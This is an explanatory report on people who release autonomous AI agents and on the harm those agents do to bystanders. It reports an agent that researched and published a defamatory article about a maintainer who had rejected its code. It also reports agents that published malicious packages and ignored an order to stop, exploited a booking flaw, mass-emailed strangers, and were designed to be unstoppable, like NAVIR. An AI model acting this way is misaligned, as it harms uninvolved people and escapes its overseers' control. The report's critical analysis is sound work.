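These cases show what can go wrong, but the researchers were looking for failures and did not measure how often they happen. They also report attacks that did not work, including a request to help fake an email's sender. The software was at an early stage, and newer models may do better. But the tests also had owners who were paying attention and could reverse some of the damage, which Pip does not have at 3 a.m.

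### OpenClaw and Moltbook since the spring

In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation would take over OpenClaw (Willison, 2026). Meta bought Moltbook the following month, according to Wilson and colleagues.

OpenClaw continued to attract developers. By Steinberger's own count, which The AI Corner reported in August, more than 18,000 people had raised a problem or proposed a change, and almost 3,000 had contributed code. These figures leave out people who only use the software. Weidener and colleagues report that security researchers found over 15,200 OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet in early 2026. That is a rough minimum for the number of users, because the search would have missed panels that were properly protected.

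Large companies have since adopted the design for ordinary customers. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September. Muse has a SOUL.md file almost identical to OpenClaw's, and a senior Meta executive acknowledged OpenClaw as an inspiration. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that the 500,000 users sent two million prompts in the first week. That is an average of four each, so people were probably trying Muse out on the errands Meta built it for, such as planning trips and tracking expenses.

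### How many people let an agent loose?

Most people who have an agent that keeps running use it as an assistant. It may work overnight and read their email, but it has limited tasks, uses accounts they control and reports to them. If they connect it to Moltbook, they give up approving its posts but little else. Jonas also gave up control of the money and the accounts, and he did not limit his agent's goal.

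None of the studies of Moltbook counts people like Jonas. The 17,000 owners include everyone who registered an agent, whether they watched it closely, forgot about it or used it to send spam. Li classified 15.3% of accounts as autonomous. If the same share of owners had left an agent to post by itself, there would be about 2,600 of them. This estimate could be several times too high or too low, because Li's method probably misses many scheduled agents, some owners had hundreds of accounts, and regular posts do not show that the owner had stopped reading them. It also covers only one website in its first two weeks.

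Of 629 accounts that Li initially classified as autonomous, 75% posted nothing more in the few extra days that the study ran. Li suggests that their owners had been experimenting and then abandoned the agents.

Probably far fewer people also give an agent money and an open-ended goal, but no reliable figure exists. The number could grow quickly, because anyone who already runs OpenClaw can turn an assistant into something like Pip by rewriting a checklist and giving it a wallet key.

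## How did an unsupervised agent come to attack a software volunteer?

An agent can harm a stranger even if it has no money to spend. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which had a GitHub account and a blog, published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh wrote four blog posts investigating the attack, and the agent's anonymous operator eventually came forward and described how they had set it up.

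### The rejected change

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts in the Python programming language. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that coding agents had been producing more low-quality contributions than the volunteers could review, so the project required a human to take part in any new code and show that they understood it.

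On 10 February MJ Rathbun, posting as crabby-rathbun, proposed replacing one function with another that gave the same result faster. According to Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a saved copy of the proposal, the new version cut the time for one operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second. The agent took these timings from the project's description of the task, which Shambaugh had written. He had found the improvement, measured it and described the solution so that a new programmer would have an easy first task. This took him longer than making the change would have.

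He closed the proposal, pointing out that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was for humans. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. One reader of his blog objected that a human beginner would have wasted their time too. That is fair, but the maintainers made this decision only after he had closed the proposal.

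### The article and the apology

The agent searched Shambaugh's coding history and the internet for information about him, then wrote a piece of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It posted a link beneath the closed proposal with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In its article, the agent mainly accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy. Longterm Wiki's *Gatekeeping in Open Source*, a partial copy of the article, lists seven speed improvements by Shambaugh that matplotlib had accepted, which the agent contrasted with the rejection of its own. The list is irrelevant to Shambaugh's stated reason for the rejection, that he had set the task aside for a beginner. The agent also speculated that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh found invented details in the article, along with personal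 information that the agent had used to argue that he was "better than this".

A second post, "Two Hours of War", listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent then apologised on GitHub and in another post, which began by admitting "I crossed a line", according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. The web addresses of the article and the apology both contain the date 11 February. The article stayed online, however, and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects. The apology is weak evidence of regret, and the article is weak evidence of anger, because a model can write either in response to the text in its transcript.

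Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" in his first post, but in his second he wrote that it had been effective, because by his rough estimate about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. He noticed that these comments mostly appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's article instead of to his own account of events or the GitHub discussion.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations Shambaugh never wrote. His blog blocks AI programs, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them and retracted the article, and Shambaugh praised the reporter for taking responsibility. MJ Rathbun did not directly cause this error, but Shambaugh now had two sets of false statements about him online. He worried that an employer's AI might find them when reviewing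 a job application.

The volunteer was better prepared than most people would be. He recognised the author as an agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive human might hurt him. He had already removed his details from the sites of companies that sell personal data, and he had time to write a reply the same day.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh quotes them describing the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and propose the fixes, and to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything. They had also told it to blog frequently, so they could read about its work instead of receiving messages.

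The operator ran OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the agent away from their personal files, and gave it separate accounts. This protected the operator but not the people the agent interacted with on GitHub. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. As a result, outsiders cannot tell which model wrote the article, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the model as unknown.

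Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". OpenClaw agents in the Bau Lab's study repeatedly asked their owners for instructions. If MJ Rathbun did the same, the operator's reply discouraged it from checking in, which was the habit most likely to have prevented the article.

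The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the article before the agent published it. The denial, as Shambaugh quotes it, includes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the statements on either side suggest that the operator left out a "not".

When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator's only instruction was "you should act more professional". They let it run for six days after the article and did not explain why. Their apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

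This operator knew something had gone wrong and could have stopped the agent at any time, unlike Jonas, who might not look at Pip for weeks. Shambaugh thinks the operator was too interested in how the experiment would turn out. He asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

### What the persona file contained

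The operator published the agent's SOUL.md. It contains no orders to harm anyone or retaliate, and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The table compares it with the standard OpenClaw file that Wilson and colleagues reproduce.

| Subject | Standard file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone" | "Your a scientific programming God!" |
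| Opinions | The agent may disagree and have preferences | "Have strong opinions"; stop hedging |
| Conflict | No matching line among its core principles | "Don't stand down"; push back when necessary |
| Speech | No matching line among its core principles | "Champion Free Speech" |
| Public actions | "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)" | No matching line |
| Limits | Respect the owner's privacy; behave like a guest | "Don't be an asshole"; leak nothing private; "Everything else is fair game" |

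The most important line that the standard file lacks is "Don't stand down." The instruction applies if the agent is right, and it adds that the agent should not let humans or other AIs "bully or intimidate" it. The timings showed that the new code was faster, so the model had some grounds for treating itself as right. The line also gave the model a ready way to describe anyone who refused the code, as someone trying to bully or intimidate it. Calling the agent a programming god made a refusal even harder to reconcile with its role.

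Other lines in the file should have discouraged the attack. The instruction to call things out comes with "Charm over cruelty", and the article broke the rule against being an asshole. The agent also ignored an instruction to be brief. It did follow the advice to swear, calling the rejection "so fucking absurd". The swearing suggests that the file influenced the article, though the agent did not follow every instruction.

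MJ Rathbun also had no written instruction to be cautious about public actions, which may be just as important. A model with strong opinions could have drafted the same article and left it in a folder for its owner, but MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog often.

It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file. They assumed some of the changes happened after they connected the agent to Moltbook. But the line about free speech misspells "amendment", and the one about being a god uses "your" instead of "you're". Shambaugh thinks these sound like a person, and language models rarely make such mistakes unless they are copying someone.

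The file also had little time to drift. *Automated public shaming of open source*, a newsletter post that condemns the deployment as deeply irresponsible, uses the agent's website to estimate that the article appeared within four days of the agent's launch. An agent that woke every half-hour would still have had about 190 opportunities to edit its file, so self-editing remains possible, though the operator has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation.

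### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives each a probability. These are his personal judgements, not the result of a calculation.

He thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without its operator ordering, reading or approving it. GitHub records show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours in, and the proposal and apology also came within those 59 hours. It also researched and wrote consecutive posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have by hand.

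The writing style also suggests that the agent wrote its own posts. They have the headings, bold type and steady tone typical of a language model, while the operator's writing rambles and has spelling mistakes. The operator also uses curly apostrophes, and the agent uses straight ones. Shambaugh adds that a troll probably wouldn't have made the agent apologise and then attack nobody else.

His 75% covers two possibilities: the operator wrote a combative persona file and then neglected the agent, or the agent made the file more combative itself. He suspects a mixture, in which the operator supplied several lines and the agent edited and added others.

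Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator could have sent the agent a message at any point in the 59 hours, and only they have the logs. They are anonymous, waited six days to come forward and could have invented their account, including the persona file. They may also have had a financial motive, because someone created a memecoin called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story taking off on Hacker News. Shambaugh suspects that outsiders created it, which fits the earlier cases, where strangers created GOAT and LOBSTAR.

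The remaining 5% covers the possibility that a person wrote the article, or prompted a chatbot to write it, with no agent involved. As evidence for this possibility, Shambaugh notes that no agent was known to have made such an attack before. He also cites the doubtful estimate that people were behind 54% of Moltbook's activity.

The records and the writing style are good evidence against a human impostor, but much weaker evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent given a one-line instruction to retaliate would have produced the same article at the same speed. If the impostor theory is wrong, Shambaugh's figures imply a 21% chance (20/95) that the operator was directing the agent. That estimate depends heavily on how much one trusts the operator, who is anonymous and has a reason to play down their role. Willison was also unsure. He thought an OpenClaw agent might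 do this on its own, but that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

Shambaugh argues that neither explanation is reassuring. If the operator ordered the attack, one person could use a hundred agents to harass thousands of people. If the agent acted on its own, it attacked someone because he was in its way. He wrote on Hacker News that the second case would be worse, because it would also show how easily someone could produce such attacks on purpose.

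Whether the operator meant harm matters for prevention. Someone who wants to harass a person can delete any safeguard from a program on their own computer, but a careless operator probably won't bother. If this operator's account is true, a default that held back posts about named people until the operator had read them might have prevented the article.

### Can an experiment settle whether to blame the persona file?

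Shambaugh treats personality drift as one possibility in the MJ Rathbun case, but Wilson and colleagues cite the case as a documented example of it. Their Moltbook experiment offers some evidence on the related question of how much a persona file affects an agent's behaviour compared with its model and operating rules.

The researchers measured the length of the agents' writing and counted phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" to measure how argumentative it was. Every row of the table except the first covers four agents.

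| What the researchers changed | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard agent) | 10.8 |
| Persona file | 3.2 to 32.7 |
| Model | 13.6 to 20.2 |
| Rules on autonomy and memory | 4.8 to 7.0 |

Contrarian, an agent whose persona file was written to make it argue, had the highest score. It used disagreement phrases three times as often as the standard agent, though both ran on the same model. This supports the idea that a page of English can make an agent much more combative.

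Guardrail instructions had less effect. Two agents told to check each action for accuracy, safety and validity before going ahead averaged 5.9 disagreement phrases per 100 sentences, compared with 6.0 for two agents told to act freely on their own judgement. With only two agents in each group, a difference that small means nothing, and it gives no reason to think that telling MJ Rathbun to check itself would have made it less argumentative.

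The experiment does not show that a persona file can cause an attack. An agent can use "but" often without insulting anyone, and the researchers did not test how agents respond when someone rejects their work. Changing the model while keeping the standard persona file also raised the disagreement score, to as much as 20.2, almost double the standard agent's. MJ Rathbun's operator was switching models, so the choice of model may also have mattered.

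Researchers could test the persona file's effect more directly by giving several models MJ Rathbun's task, half the time with its persona file and half with the standard one. They would reject the code a hundred times under each condition and count how often the agent attacked the reviewer. For now, the file is a plausible contributing cause. So are the operator's instructions to blog often and not to ask for help, which were not in the file.

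### AI Village's acts of kindness

Two months earlier, AI Village had also let agents bother strangers. The public project, run by an organisation called Sage, gives AI agents open-ended goals and lets visitors watch their screens. On 25 December 2025 the goal was to do "random acts of kindness", according to Gizmodo's *Legendary dev loses his mind over AI agents unsolicited act of kindness*.

One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for decades of work. Willison (2025) reproduces Pike's response in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. Pike condemned the money and equipment that companies were putting into AI, and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was "this angry".

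The agents also messaged many other people. In a summary quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, AI Village wrote that the agents had taken the goal as an instruction to "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Guido van Rossum, who created Python, and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained. The agents then started designing a system for contacting only people who had opted in.

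Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied publicly to Willison, acknowledging that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defending the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals. Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI* quotes the project's admission that its agents had "only recently begun mass-emailing" and that it probably should have changed their prompt sooner. The revised prompt included an instruction not to send unsolicited email.

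Willison considered MJ Rathbun's conduct significantly worse than that of AI Village's agents, because they had not attacked anyone's reputation to get their code accepted. The operators also behaved differently. Pike could see from the email's address which project had sent it, and a named person answered the criticism, whereas Shambaugh had to publish an appeal for MJ Rathbun's operator to contact him.

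AI Village was easier to correct because it was identifiable, but that did not protect the first people its agents emailed, who had never agreed to take part. The remedy was also a soft constraint, and a program that blocked email to any address not on an approved list would have been more reliable.

People were running experiments like this on strangers long before language models. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* points out that Pike himself designed Mark V. Shaney, a 1980s program that posted computer-generated text to an online discussion group. Many readers took it for a person.

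### Other bystanders in 2026

MJ Rathbun's case is one of many in *Scheming in the wild*, an April 2026 study that searched public reports for AI systems acting against people's wishes. In another case, an OpenClaw agent suggested making dummy packages for the software registry NPM as an educational exercise. It obtained its user's passwords and published malicious packages to the live registry, where other programmers could have downloaded them. It continued after the user told it to stop, and the user couldn't remove the packages because the agent had caused problems with the account's two-step login. The evidence is an email exchange with a malware expert, not a record of the agent's actions, though the study considers the exchange authentic.

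Newer models have also behaved like this in tests. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that agents had taken unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

A smaller but clearer case of harm to a bystander happened the same month. In *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, Sharma (2026) reports that Andrew, an Australian man who works for an AI company, asked OpenClaw to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude, found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed.

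凤凰网's *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes what happened next. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether there was any way to move up. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew only to third. He immediately told it to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't. At his request, it then reported the flaw to the software's maker.

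Andrew had not released his agent the way MJ Rathbun's operator had, because he gave it a definite task and was there to see the result. But he had only asked a question, and the agent acted before he could object. Because he was paying attention, the software's maker learned of the flaw, but he noticed too late to help the person who had been first in line.

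## Why do people release agents like these?

Andrew only wanted a place in a gym class, but people who release agents on purpose give many other reasons. Some are curious, some are making art, and some want followers or money. Others describe their agents as research, as a warning, or as a step towards freeing AI from human control. Most seem to have several of these motives. Their accounts are not always reliable, because research is a more respectable motive than hoping a token's price will rise.

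### Curiosity, research and warnings

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, connected his own agent to Moltbook and found that its posts read much like the others there, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. This was some evidence that agents could have written the site's stranger posts without a person dictating them. He also noted that copies of Claude, the model behind many of the agents, tend to drift into discussing consciousness when they talk to each other. One agent is a small sample, but the test took little effort and was unlikely to bother anyone on a site meant for agents.

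The makers of TEE_HEE, the agent that had sole control of its X account for a week, had a more specific goal. They wanted to show how to prove that no human is controlling an AI. The release tested security hardware, and they published their method step by step. They also wanted a spectacle. Nous Research compared existing agents to a tightrope walker with safety ropes and asked for "the AI Philippe Petit", after the man who walked a tightrope between the towers of the World Trade Center.

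It is harder to find people who release agents to warn others. Qu and colleagues want to warn people that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, but they do so by defining such agents and reviewing existing techniques, which harms nobody. The Bau Lab researchers did run agents to find failures, but they mostly tested them on one another. Some people took ChaosGPT as a warning, but there is no good evidence that its operator meant it as one.

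### Art, attention and money

Ayrey started Truth Terminal as an art project, but he also hoped to influence future models. Other artists have explored similar ideas without giving an agent money. Cyanne van den Houten's *Behind the Black Wall* began as an imaginary recovery centre for chatbots that companies had withdrawn, such as Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica. Its bots respond to messages with text, light and sound, and the work raises the question of whether it is ethical to confine AI.

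Audiences can also consider something art when its maker didn't present it that way. Schlicht opened Moltbook as a forum, and Spike Art Magazine's *When Bots Watch Themselves* discusses it as related to non-human performance art. So the label "art" is weak evidence of why an operator released an agent.

Attention and money are hard to separate as motives. Fall's HustleGPT attracted followers and investors before it had any significant sales. Toolkits have since made it much cheaper to launch an agent in the hope of similar results. People had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*.

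Launching one of those agents could make financial sense even if most of them fail. Suppose a launch costs $20 and one in 500 agents becomes popular enough to earn its creator $50,000 in trading fees. The average launch then brings in $100. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone might keep launching agents without expecting any particular one to succeed.

Companies that rent out computing also profit from released agents, because they earn money whenever an agent is running, whether or not it does anything useful. In March 2026 io.net, a network that rents out the graphics chips (GPUs) most AI runs on, launched a service that lets agents buy computing themselves. The press release, *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), advertises that this happens "without human intervention".

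### Freedom from human control

Some people say AI should be free for its own sake. Nous Research's announcement describes AIs as "genuine subjects" with a right to refuse requests that conflict with their own interests. But it also calls the agent a "pet rock", and the makers pointed out that they could shut down the machine it ran on. They seem to have been at least half joking, and they acted more cautiously than their announcement suggested.

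Crypto developers more often want to keep humans away from an agent's money and accounts because they don't trust the humans. The best evidence is from Hu, Liu and Rong (2025). *Trustless Autonomy* draws on their interviews with 13 people, including developers, company founders and researchers, who had experience of deploying agents on blockchains or in secure enclaves, which the paper calls "decentralised agents".

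Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The interviewers asked what had attracted participants to these agents, what they expected, what had been difficult and what might go wrong. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, whose speakers included Vitalik Buterin, who later criticised Automaton, and Shaw Walters, a co-founder of ElizaOS.

Hu and colleagues identified trust as the main motive. One participant told them that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said crypto traders like an agent to hold its own wallet because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". A token is dumped when its maker suddenly sells a large holding and leaves everyone else with the losses. Participants also valued secure enclaves, which can stop a developer from keeping a back door, and disliked systems that a single company can alter. One liked that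 an agent would keep applying a group's rules after the people who wrote them had left, and that nobody would have to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

The argument about dumping is sound but limited. If only the agent can use the key, its maker can't take the tokens in that wallet, although the maker may own others. But the agent may still lose them, as Lobstar Wilde did when it sent a stranger its entire holding. One participant said people had flooded a Spore.fun agent's Twitter feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent's memory recorded the token as its own. The maker is the person best placed to correct such a mistake, but can't do so without access.

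### What worried the builders

The participants were less confident when the conversation turned to what could go wrong. Hu and colleagues report several worries:

- An agent can't feel pain or fear a penalty, so punishment won't deter it.
- It is technically hard to prove that someone has shut an agent down for good and that it won't start again elsewhere.
- On one participant's app, agents published material that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete it.
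- Developers may be responsible for an agent's coin even if a stranger created it. One thought that his team was, because it controlled whether the agent kept running.

The participant who worried about legal responsibility also compared the risks of an agent that nobody can correct to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Hu and colleagues found that builders had not fully foreseen many of the problems before deploying their agents.

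Another participant had helped add an automatic kill switch to Spore.fun that stopped an agent if its coin's market value fell for two weeks. This is a good way to remove unpopular agents, but it works poorly on harmful ones, because an agent that cheated people and attracted more buyers would have kept running.

The builders also disagreed about how independent their agents were. One said that his team's agent ran entirely in an enclave and that its developer could not open its email or Twitter account. Another pointed out that the models and much of the software were still centralised. A third said most agents would fail if someone cut off their data or their access to a model.

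### What the interviews cannot show

Hu and colleagues found some participants by emailing known developers and others through those developers' contacts, which they acknowledge tends to produce people with similar backgrounds. At least five of the 13 worked for or had founded companies that provide decentralised infrastructure and whose selling point is trust, so their answers may be sincere but are also close to a sales pitch.

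The answers explain why a customer might prefer an agent that its maker can't control, but they are less helpful for understanding why a particular person decided to make one. Someone who believes in decentralisation may also want to get rich, but is more likely to tell an interviewer about the belief.

The study also doesn't cover the motives of most other people in this history, such as those who tried AutoGPT in 2023 or the owners of OpenClaw agents. It took place before OpenClaw existed. Thirteen interviews can't show how common any motive is even within crypto, and people who released an agent anonymously and regretted it are unlikely to have taken part.

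The paper's introduction also describes Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot that manages its own account and wallet, but Ayrey controlled both. The error matters because Truth Terminal is the paper's first example of the kind of agent the builders wanted.

### NAVIR

NAVIR combined art, profit and a belief in machine independence. A group called Moloch Research made it, launched it in November 2024, and later described it as performance art about an AI with the "sole purpose of power-seeking via hoarding GPU compute".

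NAVIR had a memecoin, REX, from the start. Mobula's *Rex*, a page on a crypto price site, carries the project's own description, in which the makers call REX a meme project "created" by their bot (the quotation marks are in the original). Every day, NAVIR was supposed to sell some SOL, destroy the REX it had collected in fees and buy GPU credits from io.net. A passage written in NAVIR's voice calls for gathering "followers and compute power" and predicts that rival agents will "forever be dependent on humans". It casts NAVIR in the same kind of villain's role that ChaosGPT's operator wrote.

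According to the same description, REX reached a market value of $50 million within a day. The highest price listed on CoinGecko is $0.02478, on 17 November 2024. At that price, the maximum supply of about 971 million tokens would have been worth $24 million, less than half the claimed figure. CoinGecko may have missed an earlier peak, but the claim looks inflated.

By 2025 the makers were presenting NAVIR as a serious system. In a white paper, they said it would rent servers from many independent hosts in different countries and pay for each from a different wallet. If one host closed a server, NAVIR would start another. They wrote that once NAVIR was running, "no one will have the power to stop it".

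One question in the white paper's Q&A was whether people could use the technology for harm. Moloch Research replied that any powerful technology could be misused and added, "We aren't concerned with defining what's harmful or beneficial". Another question was how the makers would prevent the AI from evolving in dangerous directions. They answered, "We are here to break the rules, not define them."

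These answers may have been part of the performance. The group named itself after a god associated with child sacrifice, and a villainous manifesto suits an artwork about a power-hungry machine. But the makers were also writing the software, and a server that nobody can shut down works the same way even if they are joking.

### Did NAVIR work?

In September 2025, Moloch Research asked Akash users for $150,000 in its *Digital Immortality Framework*. Akash is a marketplace for renting computing power from independent hosts, and holders of its token vote on how to spend a common fund. According to the framework, NAVIR already managed a treasury of more than $366,000 and its own servers "without human intervention".

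About 79% of the votes were against the request and 4% in favour. Moloch Research said it had asked for all the money at once by mistake. In October it tried again with *REVISED* (2025), a request for $75,200 upfront and the rest later. About 54% of the votes were against this request and 43% in favour.

Some version of NAVIR probably did run. The makers reported that a new server took two to five minutes to start and that the whole system cost $200 to $400 a month, so $366,000 would cover at least 76 years. They also said that Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, had reviewed the code without raising technical concerns.

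The more ambitious claims are less well supported. The makers described NAVIR on their website as "not hosted, owned, or controlled by any single entity", as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence*. But an agent needs its wallet key to pay for servers, and if the key is stored on an ordinary rented machine, the machine's owner may be able to copy it and take the money. Moloch Research acknowledged this problem in both requests. In the second, it called secure control of the key "the missing piece" and said it had a prototype that would divide the key among three programs so that no single host had all of it. It did not explain in either request whether the makers could still access the wallets.

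The treasury may not have been worth what the makers said, either. They did not break down the $366,000 in their requests, but they connected it with REX. At one point in 2025, Mobula showed a market value of $10.7 million for REX but only $906 available to trade against, so anyone selling a large holding there would have received very little. By August 2026, REX had fallen 99.9% from its peak price, according to CoinGecko, and the entire supply was worth about $32,000. If NAVIR's treasury was mostly REX, most of its 76 years of funding had disappeared.

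NAVIR also published signed status updates, which its makers called "proof of life", on the Solana blockchain. These can show that something with the right key was active at a certain time, but anyone with the key could have sent the same message, so they can't show that no person was helping.

In the requests, the makers also planned about 3,600 more hours of human work over nine months, at $50 an hour for the main development and $21.75 for the rest. NAVIR may have been able to replace a failed server, but people were still designing it, repairing it and raising money for it. So it was an unfinished attempt at an unstoppable agent, and its makers had described it as more independent than it was.

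By this stage they were also pitching a business. They predicted that Akash could earn $470 million a year from about 167,000 autonomous applications paying $234 a month each. That figure is a guess based on Akash winning 1% of a projected $47 billion market, not on customers.

Fear of danger doesn't seem to be why Akash's users rejected NAVIR. In the six main comments on the GitHub discussion of Moloch Research's *Revised Proposal*, no one asked whether an unstoppable agent was a good idea. Two people offered to help. Another called the project expensive, but hoped it would pass and asked the makers to publish its components separately.

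### Comparing motives with conduct

What people do is usually better evidence of their motives than what they say. The table compares five projects.

| Project | Stated purpose | Tokens | Who was behind it | What they published | Response to harm or complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE_HEE | Prove that an AI controls its own accounts | Makers disclaimed any link to a token | Two named organisations; individuals listed by online handle | Method and code, with some links to evidence missing | No serious complaint known |
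| AI Village | Observe agents with open-ended goals | None reported | Named organisation and staff | Agents' screens, live | Changed the prompt after its agents had sent hundreds of emails |
| Truth Terminal | Art, and influencing future AI | Ayrey personally held 1.25 million GOAT | Ayrey, under his own name | Many of the conversations behind the project | Filtered out some crypto accounts and continued |
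| NAVIR | Art, later independent AI | REX, from the start | A group name and the handle "cryptobushi" | Claims about performance; promised to release the code | No specific victim known; declined to define harm |
| MJ Rathbun | Contribute to scientific software | A stranger probably created RATHBUN | Anonymous | Persona file, after the attack | Let the agent run for six more days |

Owning tokens gives an operator a reason to exaggerate and to keep going, but the operator may still be sincere about art or research. Ayrey started months before anyone gave him a token, so money can't have been his only reason. TEE_HEE's makers could easily have launched a coin, but they wrote in capital letters that the agent was not affiliated with one. Giving up money they might have made is stronger evidence of their motives than a mission statement.

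Anonymity is harder to interpret. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, a core team behind one of the big crypto toolkits says that founders who identify themselves signal commitment, and that their agents do better. A named person has a reputation to lose. But some people stay anonymous because they fear harassment, and an anonymous operator can still provide an address for complaints. MJ Rathbun's operator gave Shambaugh no way to reach them.

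The Polish operator openly reported that the agent had earned far less than its server cost. Someone who mainly wanted attention would probably have made the result sound better. Wen, by contrast, would not say which Automatons were making money.

Operators show their motives most clearly in how they respond when their agent hurts someone, because stopping the agent means giving up whatever they were getting from it. AI Village responded better than MJ Rathbun's operator, who let the agent continue.

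Good motives don't prevent harm either. GOAT's late buyers lost their money even though Ayrey was probably sincere.

### What would make it an experiment?

Nous Research and MJ Rathbun's operator both described their projects as social experiments. That description can be honest, but people can also use it to excuse whatever goes wrong by calling it a finding.

An experiment needs a question that the results could answer in more than one way. "What will happen if I let it loose?" does not qualify, because any outcome would count as an answer. Whether an agent can contribute to scientific software is a better question, because an operator could decide in advance how many accepted changes would count as success and compare the agent's record with that of human beginners.

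It also needs a stopping rule, set beforehand, for when to end it. This protects other people and makes the result more informative. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each day of doing something strange enough to reach the news. The chance of this happening at least once in *n* days is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 13% after a week and 87% after 100 days. An operator who keeps going until something dramatic happens will almost certainly get a story, but will learn little from it about how the agent normally behaves. The goal "Become rich and famous" doesn't include a stopping rule, though TEE_HEE's seven-day limit on its control of the account was a partial one.

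Finally, the people affected should be able to agree or refuse. Hu and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics board and informed consent from all 13 participants before asking them about their work. A hobbyist doesn't need approval from such a board before releasing an agent that writes to strangers.

Consent is hard to get on the open internet because an operator can't know in advance whom an agent will contact. Ethics boards sometimes waive the consent requirement when the risk is minimal and asking everyone would make the research impossible. A bot that posts harmless jokes on its own account might meet that standard, since people can ignore it. An agent that emails strangers or writes about named people would be less likely to.

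Jonas could turn Pip into a real experiment. For example, he could test whether the instruction "Have strong opinions" makes an agent ruder by running two copies, one with that line in its persona file and one without. Both would reply only to people who had signed up on a page explaining the project. He would shut them down after two weeks, after spending $100 or at the first serious complaint, whichever came first, and then publish every post, including the dull ones. This would cost less than the $500 he gave Pip, and he would learn more from it. It would also be much less likely to make him famous, so his willingness to do it would be some evidence that he released an agent to learn something rather than to get attention.

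## How far would individual experimenters go?

An operator can give up a bounded goal, control of the money, control of the accounts, approval of actions and the off-switch. The table compares eight agents on these, the remaining safeguard and how the run ended. "Shared" means the agent could use the money or account but its operator could probably still take it back.

| Agent | Bounded goal | Money | Accounts | Approval | Off-switch | Safeguard kept | What ended the run |
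|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Given up | Had none | Apparently kept | Given up | Kept | Few tools | Unclear; Twitter apparently banned the account |
| Truth Terminal, 2024 | Given up | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Ayrey chose the posts | No end reported; a foundation took over the wallets |
| TEE_HEE, 2024 | Given up | Given up | Given up for a week | Given up | Kept | Timer to return the account | Sole control was due to end after seven days |
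| NAVIR, 2024 | Given up | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | None known | Unclear; its coin lost 99.9% of its value |
| Spore.fun, 2024 | Given up | Given up | Given up | Given up | Kept | Kill switch | All 13 descendants died; the founder was alive in May 2025 |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Given up | Had none | Shared | Given up | Kept | Virtual machine, which protected only the operator | Went quiet after its victim asked for a shutdown |
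| Automaton, 2026 | Given up | Given up | Varied by creator | Given up | Varied by creator | Three written laws | Each agent stops when its money runs out |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | A target but no deadline | Shared | Shared | Given up | Kept | Pash could stop and restart it | No end reported |

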